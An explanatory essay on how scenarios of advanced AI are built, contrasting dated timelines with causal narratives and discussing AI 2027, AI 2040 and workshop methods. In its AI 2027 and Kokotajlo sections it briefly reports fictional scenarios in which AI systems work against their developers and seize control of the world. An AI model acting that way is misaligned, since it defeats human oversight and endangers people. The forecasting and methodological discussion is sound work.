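# Building scenarios of advanced AI: timelines, causal narratives and the methods behind them

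## What is the difference between a timeline and a causal narrative?

A scenario of advanced AI describes one way the technology and the world around it might develop. Forecasters write scenarios to work out what they expect, while governments and companies write them to prepare for surprises. Some scenarios go through the future by date, a month or a year at a time. Others start from claims about what causes what, and may contain no dates. Many combine the two approaches, which readers easily confuse because a list of events in date order looks much like an explanation.

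The practice goes back to the 1950s, but computer scientists adopted it late. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, searched a decade of papers in the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library and found 59 that used scenarios to explore an emerging technology. These papers averaged two a year from 2015 to 2020, and 15 appeared in 2024. Twenty-one were mainly about AI, and 20 of those came out in 2022 or later.

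### Scenario, forecast and plan

Futurists often complain about the word "scenario". *The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007) found more than two dozen definitions. Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, think the complaint is overdone. They collected 405 statements beginning "a scenario is" or "scenarios are", discarded those that didn't define anything, and counted the words in the remaining 77. The most common were "future" (85 uses), "description" (28) and "possible" (26). They used the most common words to write a composite definition, in which a scenario is a possible and coherent story about the future, shaped by forces outside its users' control, and is one of a set of differing alternatives.

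For most purposes, a scenario can be defined loosely as a description of a possible future, usually with the path that leads to it. It need not be a prediction. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a US government report, describes the purpose of scenarios as informing decisions under uncertainty.

A point forecast commits the forecaster to a single value, such as 2028 for the year in which a state first steals a leading AI model, and anyone can later check whether it was right. A scenario shows how several events might fit together, and its writer may have no view on whether they will happen.

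A plan, by contrast, sets out what somebody intends to do. Bishop and his co-authors divide a full foresight project into six steps: framing the question, scanning for information, forecasting, choosing a preferred future, planning and acting. The forecasting step produces scenarios, and the planning step produces a strategy. They therefore call writing the stories "scenario development" and the whole project "scenario planning". For example, a laboratory that decides to move its models to a more secure data centre by March 2028 has a plan. A story in which spies get in the month before is a scenario, which the laboratory can use to test the plan.

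### From RAND to Shell

Herman Kahn began the modern practice of building scenarios in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. According to Millett's *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (2009), Kahn laid out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union to convince the Air Force that different sequences of events could end very differently. The word "scenario" came from the film business. Spaniol and Rowland repeat one account in which the humorist Leo Rosten suggested it because "screenplay" didn't sound dignified enough.

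In *The Year 2000* (1967), Kahn and Anthony Wiener, by then colleagues at the Hudson Institute, gave what Spaniol and Rowland call probably the most accepted definition of scenarios. They described them as "hypothetical sequences of events" constructed to focus attention on causal processes and decision points. By this definition, a scenario should give the reader not only a sequence of events but also some idea of what drove them and where somebody could have chosen differently. Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, an extract from the book, says that a detailed scenario gives the analyst a feel for the "branching points dependent upon critical choices", and that the analyst can then explore the branches one by one.

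Business planners changed the idea when they borrowed it. Ian Wilson at General Electric and Pierre Wack at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell both approached Kahn, and both, in Millett's account, dropped the sequence of events in favour of alternative future states, however the world might arrive at them. Wilson's team described four futures for the American consumer market by 1980; Wack's described two for international oil to the year 2000. Wack's approach grew into the workshop method called intuitive logics, which builds a few narratives from driving forces and which still dominates the field. (The usual story, from RAND to Shell, leaves people out. MacKay and McKiernan (2018), in *Scenario Thinking*, add a French school and some early work on British public policy.)

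The tradition that dropped the sequence still kept the causes. In a passage that Spaniol and Rowland quote, Kees van der Heijden, one of its main authors, held that people conceive scenarios through causal rather than probabilistic thinking. Shell's planners cared more about why oil markets might change than about giving each step a date.

### Films and photographs

van Notten, Rotmans and colleagues (2003), in *An updated scenario typology*, drew on about 70 scenario studies to work out how scenarios differ. They arrived at 14 characteristics under three headings: why a team writes scenarios, how it goes about it, and what the scenarios contain. One of the 14 is "temporal nature", and here they contrast two types. Chain scenarios are like films, because they show the development that leads to an end state. Snapshot scenarios are like photographs: they show the end state and leave the path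 to it implicit. A set called *Scenarios Europe 2010* is their example of a chain, and a Dutch management society's scenarios of leadership in the 21st century are their example of snapshots.

A scenario can show a path through time, as a film does, without explaining it, because its dated scenes may have nothing to connect them. Van Notten and his co-authors treat explanation in a separate part of their typology, which distinguishes complex scenarios from simple ones. They define a complex scenario as having an intricate web of causally related variables, with actions that provoke reactions. A simple one may only extend a trend, as in the European Environment Agency's baseline for Europe's environment. An extended trend can include a figure for every year to 2030 but no explanation of why the figures change.

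Van Notten and colleagues' fullest example is VISIONS, a project for the European Commission that ran from 1998 to 2001 and looked 50 years ahead. Its three scenarios are chains, and they are also heavily causal. Twelve variables, from employment to energy, act on one another, and one development provokes a reaction that limits it. Even so, the typology can blur the difference between a timeline and a causal narrative. When van Notten and colleagues classified a set of scenarios by British Airways, they counted how many of its features fell on the complex side of their table. "Chain" is on that side, so a bare chronology would gain a point for complexity just because it describes a path.

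A chronological scenario, or timeline, arranges events by date. A causal scenario arranges them by cause, whether or not it includes dates. A snapshot scenario describes an end state and leaves the path to it implicit. A writer can combine these types. For example, a timeline that gives a reason for each entry is both chronological and causal.

### One story in both forms

An invented example shows how much turns on this. The timeline reads:

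- January 2028: a laboratory's AI agents do most of its coding.
- July 2028: a rival state steals the model.
- November 2028: the United States holds an election.
- January 2029: the government imposes security rules on AI laboratories.

(Anyone who follows the field may find the first date late. The example is about form, and nothing in it is a forecast.)

The causal form has the same four events and two arrows:

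- automated coding → theft of the model → security rules
- US election (no arrow in, no arrow out)

Each arrow needs a reason. The reason for the first might be that a model which does most of a laboratory's coding is worth far more to a rival than one that merely helps, so the rival's intelligence service now judges the theft worth the risk. The reason for the second might be that the theft persuades officials that laboratories can't protect such models by themselves, so they write rules. The election happens because it was already scheduled, and in this version it doesn't affect whether the rules are written.

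| Question | Timeline | Causal form |
|---|---|---|
| When does the theft happen? | July 2028 | Some time after the automation |
| How long from theft to rules? | Six months | Open |
| Why do the rules come? | Open | Because of the theft |
| Does the election bring the rules? | Open | No |
| Would the rules come without the theft? | Open | The story contains no other reason for them |

The timeline's four events make six pairs, and in each pair the earlier event either helps to cause the later one or doesn't. So 2⁶, or 64, different causal diagrams fit the timeline. Only four orders of events fit this scenario's causal diagram, because the arrows fix the order of automation, theft and rules, while the election can come before all three, after all three, or in either of the gaps between them. But each order allows any number of actual dates.

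Among the 64 diagrams, one kind will tempt almost everybody. The election comes two months before the rules, and a new presidential term begins on 20 January 2029. A reader will very likely fill in the rest: the voters chose a tougher government and the tougher government acted. Nothing in the timeline supports that. The writer may have put the election in only because it falls in that month, or because a chronology of 2028 would look odd without it. Logicians call this mistake *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, "after this, therefore because of this", and a timeline invites it at every line, since every entry comes after some other entry. (Experiments on how people interpret "plausible" stories come up later, with the question whether causal stories mislead.)

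Which reading is right matters a great deal to anyone who has to act, though not to someone who wants only the dates, which are the same in both. Knowledge of causes is what makes it possible to intervene and bring about a desired effect, as Marini and Singer put it in a discussion of causality in social science. If the theft causes the rules, a laboratory that wants to avoid them should spend money on locks, and a company that wants early warning of them should watch for break-ins. If the election causes them, locks won't help, and the company should read party platforms instead.

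The missing arrow from the election to the rules is also a strong claim. It means that the rules would have come whoever won. A critic might object that officials avoid large new rules in the last months of a campaign, so the election explains why the rules come in January and not in September. That's a good objection, and the writer could answer it by adding a third arrow, from the election to the timing of the rules. The causal form gives the critic a definite claim to dispute, whereas with only the timeline, the critic would first have to guess what the writer believed.

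Causal diagrams also leave out information. An arrow from theft to rules doesn't show whether the theft is enough by itself, whether some other shock would have had the same effect, or how long the effect takes. It is reasonable to put the dates back in after drawing the arrows, because they can reveal problems with the story. Six months, for example, is not long for a government to notice a theft, agree on who did it and draft rules, particularly across an election, and this problem would not be visible in a causal story without dates.

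A snapshot of the same future might read, "In 2030, AI laboratories work under government security rules, and a rival state runs a copy of an American model." It leaves out the events that led there and their causes, but it would be enough for a discussion of what life under such rules would be like.

### Possible, plausible, probable

A future is possible if nothing we know rules it out. It is plausible if someone who understands the subject can see how it might come about. Calling it probable is a claim about its likelihood, which needs different support. "Possible" and "plausible" are the third and fourth most common words in the definitions that Spaniol and Rowland counted, and neither "probable" nor "likely" is in the top 26.

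A story can be plausible at every step and still be improbable as a whole. To use invented numbers, the automation in the example might have a 70% chance of happening, the theft a 40% chance if the automation happens, and the rules a 50% chance if both happen. If the election is certain, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 14%. It is even lower if the months have to be right as well. Yet the arrows make the story easier to believe, because they give each event a reason.

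Kahn and Wiener valued plausibility but did not restrict scenarios to the most plausible cases, because improbable things also happen. A scenario has to start from a recognisable present, and its characters have to behave as decision-makers might. But in the text that Hudson Institute reproduces, they write that "history is likely to write scenarios that most observers would find implausible", and an analyst who considers only the most plausible cases will miss those.

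Scenario planners have long disagreed about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. Kahn saw no use for them. Wack refused to use them, partly because he wanted Shell's managers to stop relying on statistical forecasts. Wilson used them at General Electric but later stopped. Hudson Institute's *Choosing a Perspective on the Future* argues that in some situations a subjective probability may describe little except the beliefs of the person who holds it. Millett lists other objections: probabilities make a scenario look like a prediction, the least likely scenario may deserve the most attention, and teams that agree on a plausible scenario can rarely agree on how likely it is.

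Millett favours using probabilities when an organisation has the time and is willing. His best argument is that without them, executives who are supposed to treat all the scenarios alike drift towards the ones they find interesting, which tend to be the ones that suit their hopes. Having to state a probability makes them give a reason, which colleagues can then criticise. Millett had run about a hundred projects at Battelle, a research institute, using software that took up to 24 factors, each with two to four possible outcomes. Experts gave every outcome a starting probability and scored how it would affect the others, and the program used the scores to move each probability towards one or zero. A method can therefore combine claims about influence with probabilities. However, Millett's support for this approach comes from long experience with his own tool, and he reports no comparison with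 teams that didn't use it.

### What people want from scenarios

Some people want predictions from scenarios. In *Scenario types and techniques*, Börjeson and colleagues (2006) sort scenarios by whether the user asks what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. They admit that Kahn and Wiener would not have called the first kind scenarios, but include it because so many practitioners work that way.

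Scenarios were originally meant to help planners prepare for what can happen, so planners consider several possible futures, including unpleasant ones. Barnett and colleagues found that computing researchers use scenarios to anticipate threats from a technology before its launch, and also for other purposes, such as learning what the people it affects want from it.

Testing a plan calls for a narrower scenario. In an example from van Notten and his co-authors, the chipmaker AMD wrote scenarios of how its competitor Intel might respond to a new chip, to see what could go wrong with AMD's plan. A broad account of the computer industry in 2030 would have been little help.

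Persuasion is the purpose that scenario writers are least likely to announce, but Kahn and Wiener did so openly. The first use on their list is to call attention, "sometimes dramatically and persuasively", to a wider range of possibilities. The Dutch study *The Netherlands in Triplicate* included a scenario whose stated aim was to show that economic growth and environmental protection could go together. Another Dutch project, on land use in 2030, had produced three descriptive scenarios before the minister who commissioned it asked for a fourth that incorporated current government strategy. Van Notten and his co-authors consider this request a constraint on a project that was meant to be an open exploration.

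One text can serve several of these purposes, so readers may judge it by the wrong one. Suppose the rival state in the example steals the model in 2027 and no rules follow. The scenario would be wrong as a prediction about both the date and the rules, but it would still have been useful to a laboratory that had used it to practise responding to a theft.

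## How is a chronological AI scenario written?

The best-known chronological AI scenarios come from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI who now runs a small forecasting nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. He presents most of them as his best guess at what will happen, so his work is closer to forecasting than Kahn or Wack wanted theirs to be. He has used much the same procedure since 2021, and it is simple enough for anyone to copy.

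### One year at a time

Kokotajlo (2021) set out the procedure in *What 2026 looks like*. The writer starts with a history of next year, conditions on it by treating everything in it as if it had happened, and then writes the year after. This repeats until the story reaches some kind of ending. Kokotajlo wanted the result to be as realistic as he could manage, by the modest standard that he knew of no other story that was just as detailed and clearly more plausible.

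In the chapter for 2022, the big companies have models trained on pictures and video as well as text, and people pay for chatbots because they are fun. The 2023 chapter builds on this. Investors put in much more money, and the largest models now take a year and hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so anything bigger looks hard to build. As a result, nobody trains anything much larger in 2024. Companies tinker with the models they have, and the hype fades because many of the promised products haven't appeared. In 2025 engineers get better results by letting models run for longer and in groups, and one such system plays the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts. In 2026 the same technique finally produces assistants that are useful at work.

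Kokotajlo based each year's numbers on underlying trends and models. For the falling cost of training a model, he started from forecasts by another researcher, Ajeya Cotra, and assumed that costs and algorithms would improve about 50% faster than she expected in the near term. In a later comment on *What 2026 looks like*, he called these trends and models the skeleton and the story the flesh on it.

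He found the writing hard, and at many points he kept a passage that seemed implausible because he could think of nothing better. He published the chapters up to 2026 to get comments that would help him write the one for 2027, but he never finished it. The later comment describes that unfinished draft, in which AI systems take control from people. His median date for advanced AI was about 2029 at the time, so the story reached its crisis somewhat earlier than his own forecast suggested. He also thought many readers who expected decades of slow progress had found the published chapters about right without noticing where they led.

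### Draft, criticise, revise

The story began at a workshop. AI Impacts, a small research group that studies the future of AI, was collecting short "vignettes", or concrete histories of how AI might develop. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) describes a loop of four steps:

1. Write a draft, with no systematic method for choosing which future to describe.
2. Ask other people whether it is realistic.
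3. Change it in response.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the complaints about realism die down.

The group wanted to find out whether abstract views about AI had believable concrete versions, especially scenarios of human extinction and scenarios proposed as safe. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Vignettes workshop*, gave examples of useful criticism, including two that point to a missing cause. One was "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" and the other was a request to explain why and how twenty nations would promise each other not to build a certain kind of AI.

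Participants at the workshop didn't agree on what they were supposed to write. Kokotajlo recalled in an interview with Jasmine Sun, *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, that some of them, like him, wrote timelines with dated events, while many others wrote fiction about a day in somebody's life, such as a woman in 2035 talking to her AI husband. He spent perhaps a couple of hours on his draft at the workshop and then worked on it half-time for about two months.

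The criticism continued after publication. Katja Grace, who ran the workshop with him, pointed out that he had probably exaggerated how many Americans get their news from social media, and he added her correction to the text. A day after posting he learned that chatbots in China already had 10 million active users, and he added that too.

A loop like this stops when the critics run out of objections, which may happen because the story is sound or because everyone involved shares the same assumptions. It also can't show how wide the range of possible futures is, since nobody chose the scenarios to cover that range.

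### Five authors and two endings

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and four co-authors published a much larger scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen et al., 2025). It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems speed up AI research. China steals one of its models. After researchers find signs that the company's AI is working against them, a committee of officials and executives has to choose between racing on and slowing down. By the end of 2027 the company has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

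*AI 2027* was written one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until the story reached an ending. The writers then scrapped that version and wrote the whole thing again. Eli Lifland told Filan (2026), in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that he wrote a first version in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. The draft that became the published text dates from December 2024, and more than 100 people commented on it. When the writers reached the strangest parts of 2027, they stopped to run tabletop exercises for ideas. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. Kokotajlo told Sun that he estimates the total effort at about five people working full-time for more than half a year.

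Alongside the story, the team forecast computing power, security, the goals AI systems might have, the dates of key milestones and the speed of progress after them. These forecasts influenced the story to different degrees. The team used the computing figures more or less directly, because it could adjust them later without changing much else. For the AI's goals, it listed several hypotheses and used the one it thought most likely. Lifland remembers giving that hypothesis a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. The forecasts of milestone dates came late and mostly explained reasoning the team had already used. Lifland told Filan that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of rewriting, so the team made few changes of that kind.

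The first two years of the scenario are also better supported than the later ones. For 2025 and 2026, the authors largely extended straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, the AI systems in the story speed up the research that produces their successors, so progress outpaces those trends, and nobody has past data to show by how much. The team therefore starts its tabletop exercise in April 2027. AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes that month as the last point in the scenario that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction.

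The authors wrote the race ending first, in which the AI systems gain effective control of the world and kill nearly everybody in 2030. They then went back to the committee's choice and wrote a second branch, in which the company slows down and people stay in charge. They wanted to show what success might look like, and they worried that a single ending would make them seem more certain than they were.

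The slowdown branch required a different kind of writing. In 2021 Kokotajlo had complained that most authors write stories backwards, choosing an ending and arranging events to reach it. For the race ending, the team asked what would come next given everything so far. For the slowdown, they added the condition that people end up in control. That is a legitimate question, but it produces a likely path to an ending that may itself be unlikely. For a while the team tried to write a version with a pause long enough to make the AI reliably safe. They couldn't find a course of international politics for it that they believed in, so the published branch has a pause of a few months and a fair amount of luck.

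AI Futures Project's next big scenario, *AI 2040* (July 2026), goes further in this direction. It is "a recommendation, not a prediction", in which the United States and China agree to control AI chips jointly and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The story still runs year by year. But the American government makes only good decisions, by "narrative fiat" as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) puts it, while every other country acts in its own interests, including by trying to thwart the United States. So the writers fix one actor's choices in advance and use the older method for everybody else's. Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and contributed some of the text, explains that they placed the final leap to superintelligence in 2040 for narrative flow, and that if the AIs in the story needed until 2100 to be sure it was safe, people should let them have that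 time. The shorter alternative plans got less detail and ambiguous endings, as one of the writers explained in the comments on *AI 2040*.

Few outsiders have copied the method so far. The team offers $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario, and David Abecassis, an early adviser, wrote another branch of *AI 2027*. But a contest for new scenarios drew only about 15 entries, and Kokotajlo told Sun that most were poor.

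### The arithmetic of a long story

The 14% chance of the invented theft story was a product of conditional probabilities, and the same rule covers a timeline of any length. Write E₁ for the first event, E₂ for the second, and P(E₂ | E₁) for the probability of the second given that the first has happened. The probability of the full path is then

P(E₁) × P(E₂ | E₁) × P(E₃ | E₁, E₂) × … × P(Eₙ | E₁, …, Eₙ₋₁)

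If ten steps each have a probability of 0.8, the product is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. A writer who is quite confident at every step should still expect to be wrong somewhere about nine times in ten. Each step would need a probability of about 0.93 for the whole story to have an even chance.

When the probabilities of a scenario's events are multiplied together, each one has to be conditional on the events before it. Critics who use multiplication to argue that a scenario is very unlikely can get this wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 50% chance of automating coding, and that a rival has a 60% chance of stealing the model if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of theft is 35%. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.35 gives about 18% for automation followed by theft, but the correct figure is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. Earlier events in a well-made scenario raise the chances of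 later ones, so multiplying unconditional probabilities makes the scenario seem less likely than it is.

When Sun objected that the whole path is very unlikely, Kokotajlo agreed that the chance of literally this scenario happening is extremely small, but said he expects broad similarities. That reply is reasonable but incomplete. A broad claim such as "AI automates most coding before 2030" comes true on a huge number of paths, and its probability is the sum of theirs, but the author still has to say which broad claims the story stands for.

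Choosing the most likely next step every time may not produce the most likely story. Suppose the first step has a 60% chance of leading to A and a 40% chance of leading to B. After A, three continuations are equally likely, so each full path through A has a 20% probability. After B, one continuation has a 90% chance, so that full path has a 36% probability. A writer who chooses one step at a time would pick A and miss the most likely path, which goes through B.

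A scenario that follows the most likely course at every step can end up with unrealistically few surprises. Lifland gave Filan the example of some wild event with a 3% chance of happening each month. Every month the best guess is that it doesn't happen, so a writer who always goes with the best guess never includes it. Yet the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or 52%. With five independent possibilities of this kind, a reader should expect three or four shocks in two years, and the chance of none is under 3%. Lifland thinks that *AI 2027* probably has too few surprises, but he also sees a drawback to adding them, since each particular surprise is unlikely and easy for critics to single out. A writer could instead draw events at random in proportion to their probability. The result would be a more typical path, though not the single most likely one, and repeating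 the draw would show how much the stories vary.

### The year in the title

A similar gap between "likeliest" and "typical" caused the longest-running misunderstanding of *AI 2027*. Suppose a forecaster holds these invented beliefs about when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can, will arrive:

| Year | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 25% | 25% |
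| 2028 | 20% | 45% |
| 2029 | 15% | 60% |
| 2030 | 10% | 70% |
| Later | 30% | 100% |

The mode, or single most likely year, is 2027 as long as the last 30% is spread over many years. The median, the year in which the running total of probability reaches 50%, is 2029. The forecaster can therefore call 2027 the most likely year while giving a 75% chance that AGI comes later.

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the project began and moved to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. Lifland's was 2031. The team still considered 2027 the most likely year or close to it, and kept it as the scenario's date.

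Kokotajlo's median then kept moving, to the end of 2029 by August 2025 and to December 2030 by January 2026. Several newspapers, including the *Guardian* and the *Independent*, reported that the forecasters had postponed their prediction. The AI Futures Project team replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that they had never been confident in 2027 and that the articles had compared an old mode with a new median. Some articles had also mistaken the output of a computer model run on Lifland's assumptions for Kokotajlo's opinion.

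The authors are right that, comparing median with median, Kokotajlo's date moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. Those are still large revisions for nine months. The authors also concede that they hadn't reported their old medians very prominently, and they didn't add a paragraph about the difference to the foreword until November 2025. A box in the middle of the story describes the year's progress, from AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to AI that beats everyone at everything, as "roughly our median guess". That phrase seems to refer to the speed of progress once it starts, but a reader could easily think it refers to the year.

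Modes and medians also apply only to parts of a scenario. On another forum, *What 2026 looks like* was subtitled "Daniel's median future". A median requires outcomes that can be put in order, with half the probability on each side, so a date can be a median but a whole story can't.

### What the writer gets out of it

Despite those odds, Kokotajlo thinks it is worth writing the whole story down, mainly because the writer learns from doing it. He says that a possibility that sounded crazy can turn out to consist of sensible steps, and that one that sounded fine can have plot holes that can't be fixed (Collier, 2026, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*). He recommends using scenarios alongside ordinary forecasting questions, where the forecaster estimates the probability that one event will happen by a given date.

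His favourite example from 2021 is a passage about chatbots. After writing that hundreds of millions of people would be talking to them, he had to ask what those people would want to know. He realised that many would ask about the chatbots' own feelings. Companies would then have to decide what answers to train into them. He says he would never have thought of the question in the abstract. While writing an unpublished scenario at OpenAI, he noticed that companies a few months behind the leader would suddenly have a reason to campaign for safety rules.

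The failed slowdown ending is better evidence than either of these, because the authors wanted a safer route and had no reason to invent their failure to write a coherent one. That failure doesn't prove that no such route exists. They published a longer one in *AI 2040*, though they had to assume an unusually wise American government.

Writing in order also forces the author to make each period follow from the one before. If the largest models of 2023 strain the budgets of the richest companies, the author has to explain who pays for models a hundred times larger in 2024. Other people can then check the dated claims. Kokotajlo invited critics of his 2021 story to produce an equally detailed and more accurate one of their own from that year.

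All of this is testimony from people who write scenarios and like doing so. None of them compared a group that wrote year by year with a group that spent the same time on, say, a list of forecasting questions. The gaps and implications that a writer discovers while writing also don't automatically reach readers, some of whom missed where the 2021 story was heading.

### False precision

AI 2027 dates its milestones to the month mainly to keep the story's timeline consistent. In the published summary, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher in August and superintelligence in December. The most common complaint about dated scenarios is that nobody can know such things to the month, and AI 2027 itself states that the year's progress could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster. What takes twelve months in the story might therefore take ten weeks or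 five years.

Some entries have even less support. In the scenario, Vice President Vance wins the 2028 election. Kokotajlo told Sun that the team asked people in Washington, found that nobody knew, and used its best guess. The scenario states that guess as definitely as a figure for computing power that somebody spent months on.

Dates are worth keeping in a scenario because they expose problems that a vaguer story hides. In 2021 Kokotajlo quoted a fellow researcher, Buck Shlegeris, who wanted somebody to write down world GDP for every year until AI took off, because the only consistent path he could produce himself was a ridiculously fast one.

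Precise dates help the writer but mislead readers who can't see how much each date can move. Warnings in the text are evidently not enough, since *AI 2027* contained several and the newspapers still got it wrong. Printing a range next to each date would help more, as would counting some events from a milestone ("eight months after AI automates coding") instead of from the calendar, so that a delay at the start wouldn't make every later entry look false. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the same team, already judges the scenario's events separately from their calendar dates, estimating that events are moving about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

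It is practical to do this early because every date in a finished timeline depends on others. This is why the team found re-dating so laborious and published a year that was already earlier than its lead author's median estimate.

### What happens next, and why

A timeline doesn't have to state causes, but it's nearly impossible to write one without thinking about them. In principle, conditioning requires only that earlier events change the odds of later ones, which they can do without causing them. If a story has surprisingly good chatbots in 2022, the writer might expect better ones in 2023 because the first ones attracted investment, which is a causal reason. But the writer might also expect them because good chatbots in 2022 would be evidence that the technology was easier than people thought. In practice, writers usually ask what would really happen in this situation, as Kokotajlo says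 he kept asking himself, and the answer is nearly always about somebody reacting to something.

A scenario sometimes shows the reasoning behind its events. In *AI 2027*, Chinese intelligence agencies can probably steal OpenBrain's model only once, because the company will tighten its security afterwards. They must choose between taking the current model, which would speed up China's research by nearly 50%, and waiting for a better one that they may no longer be able to steal. When the committee later votes on slowing down, China is only two months behind. A reader can dispute any step in this reasoning, or ask how the vote would have gone if the theft had failed.

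Neither the Vance entry nor a passing mention of "Harris' election" in the 2024 chapter of *What 2026 looks like* offers anything of the kind. Both leave the reader with the same doubt as the election in the invented timeline, and the writers can face it too. In an early draft of *AI 2027*, California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, became law. When the bill failed, the team had to change the entry, but a list of dates doesn't show which later events had relied on it.

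## How is a scenario built from causes?

The writer of a causal scenario records from the start what depends on what, and usually collects the causes before describing any events. In intuitive logics, the workshop method that spread from Shell, a group does this with sticky notes and a whiteboard, and writes the stories last.

### From a question to four stories

Wright, Bradfield and Cairns divide the standard method into eight stages in their slides, *Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the “Intuitive Logics” method*. To illustrate the stages, suppose the health ministry of a medium-sized country with no leading AI company has to choose between a ten-year contract with a foreign laboratory and a computing centre of its own.

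The ministry first chooses a question and a date. It asks on what terms its hospitals will be able to use the world's best AI models in 2032. Farber and Lakhtakia (2008), in *Scenario Planning and Nanotechnological Futures*, recommend starting with something this specific. They follow Peter Schwartz, a former Shell planner, who started with one concern and worked outward to the forces in the wider world that affect it. A team that begins by describing the whole world of 2032 may produce a story that has little to do with hospitals.

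Next, the participants write down driving forces, the factors that push events in one direction or another. They do this alone at first and then as a group, with one force on each note. The wording should leave the direction open, as in "strictness of export rules" and not "stricter export rules". The ministry's notes might include:

- cost of training a leading model
- willingness of companies to publish models for anyone to run
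- severity of cyberattacks that use AI
- degree of rivalry between the United States and China
- strictness of export rules for AI
- patients' trust in diagnoses by AI
- number of people over 75

The group then puts related notes together and draws arrows to show which ones influence others. For example, expensive training makes companies less willing to give their models away, and both factors affect how far free models lag behind the best ones. These notes become a cluster called "gap between free and closed models". Cyberattacks and rivalry both push governments towards stricter export rules, so these notes form another cluster, "access from abroad". In the slides' example, eight notes on topics including interest rates, zoning and housing market confidence form a cluster named "level of growth in inner city housing".

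For each cluster, the group describes two outcomes that are extreme but still plausible by 2032. The free models might trail the best by a few months or by several years. The governments of countries with leading laboratories might let them sell to almost anyone, or only to close allies. The group then ranks the clusters:

| Cluster | Impact on the question | Predictability |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between free and closed models | High | Low |
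| Access from abroad | High | Low |
| Patients' trust | Moderate | Low |
| Ageing population | High | High |

The two clusters that combine high impact with low predictability become the axes of a grid. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, similarly ranks driving forces by importance and uncertainty. Ageing matters too, but the people who will be over 75 in 2032 are already in their late sixties or older, so the ministry includes it in every scenario. Pierre Wack called such a force a predetermined element. In a passage that Farber and Lakhtakia quote, he compared it to heavy rain on the upper Ganges, which lets people downstream predict what will reach them a few days later.

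| | Sales to almost anyone | Sales only to close allies |
|---|---|---|
| Free models trail by months | Buyer's market | Second source |
| Free models trail by years | One shop | Shut out |

The group agrees on a rough description of each box and divides into four teams to write the stories. Each team has to supply the key events, their order and the reasons for them. In brief, the results might be:

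- Buyer's market: companies give away models that are nearly as good as the best, because free models bring customers to their cloud services. The leading laboratories have to cut their prices, and hospitals can change supplier within weeks.
- Second source: criminals use a rented American model to shut down ports in several countries, and Washington limits the best models to close allies. Chinese companies go on publishing models that are a few months behind, because this wins them users abroad. Hospitals in the excluded countries run those.
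- One shop: training becomes so expensive that only two companies can afford it, and neither gives anything away. No government stops them from selling abroad, so hospitals get excellent models at a price that rises with every renewal.
- Shut out: training becomes just as expensive, and the attack on the ports happens as well. In 2032 hospitals outside the alliance still use models from 2028, and patients with money fly abroad for a diagnosis.

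The ministry doesn't appear in any of these stories. Wright, Cairns and colleagues explain in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems* (2019) that the basic method leaves the organisation out so that its managers can ask how they would cope with each set of conditions. The computing centre would be a good purchase in "Second source" but a poor one in "One shop", where there would be little worth running on it.

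A two-by-two grid also treats its axes as unrelated, and the arrows can show that they aren't. A government that restricts sales because it fears cyberattacks would probably also stop its companies from publishing similar models. "Second source" therefore works only if the free models come from a country outside that government's control, which is why the story needs the Chinese companies. (Planners who want more than two axes need other ways of combining them, which the next section describes.)

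Everybody may also write down the same familiar causes. In their slides, Wright and colleagues warn that reasoning forwards from causes gives plausible but not very surprising scenarios, because people draw on the past and on whatever is in the news. They describe a variant that starts with an extreme result and works backwards to its causes. The ministry would imagine, for example, that no hospital can use AI for diagnosis in 2032, and ask what could bring this about. One possible answer is a court ruling that makes AI companies liable for every wrong diagnosis, after which they all withdraw from medicine. None of the notes on the wall is about courts. The team then asks whether the result could be even more extreme, and has to write down its reasons if it thinks not.

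### What an arrow means

An arrow from one force to another stands for the claim that if somebody changed the first and left everything else alone, the second would change too. This is a stronger claim than saying that the two move together. Sales of AI textbooks and the number of accidents involving AI have probably risen together, because growing interest in AI increases both. Banning the textbooks wouldn't prevent the accidents, so no arrow belongs between them. The things that arrows connect, called nodes, must also be able to vary, so "Chinese spending on AI chips" can be a node but "China" can't.

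A small diagram of AI politics needs only five nodes and six arrows. A plus on an arrow means the second node moves in the same direction as the first, and a minus means it moves in the opposite direction.

- capabilities → incidents (+)
- incidents → public worry (+)
- public worry → regulation (+)
- capabilities → rivalry between states (+)
- rivalry between states → regulation (−)
- regulation → capabilities (−)

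Some of these arrows form feedback loops, which lead back to the node where they began. A loop with an odd number of minus signs is balancing, meaning it works against the original change. In one such loop, capabilities lead to incidents, then worry, then regulation, which holds capabilities back. Only the last arrow, from regulation to capabilities, has a minus sign. A loop with an even number of minus signs, or none, is reinforcing. The loop through rivalry has two minus signs. More capable AI makes states more afraid of falling behind, so they regulate less and capabilities grow faster.

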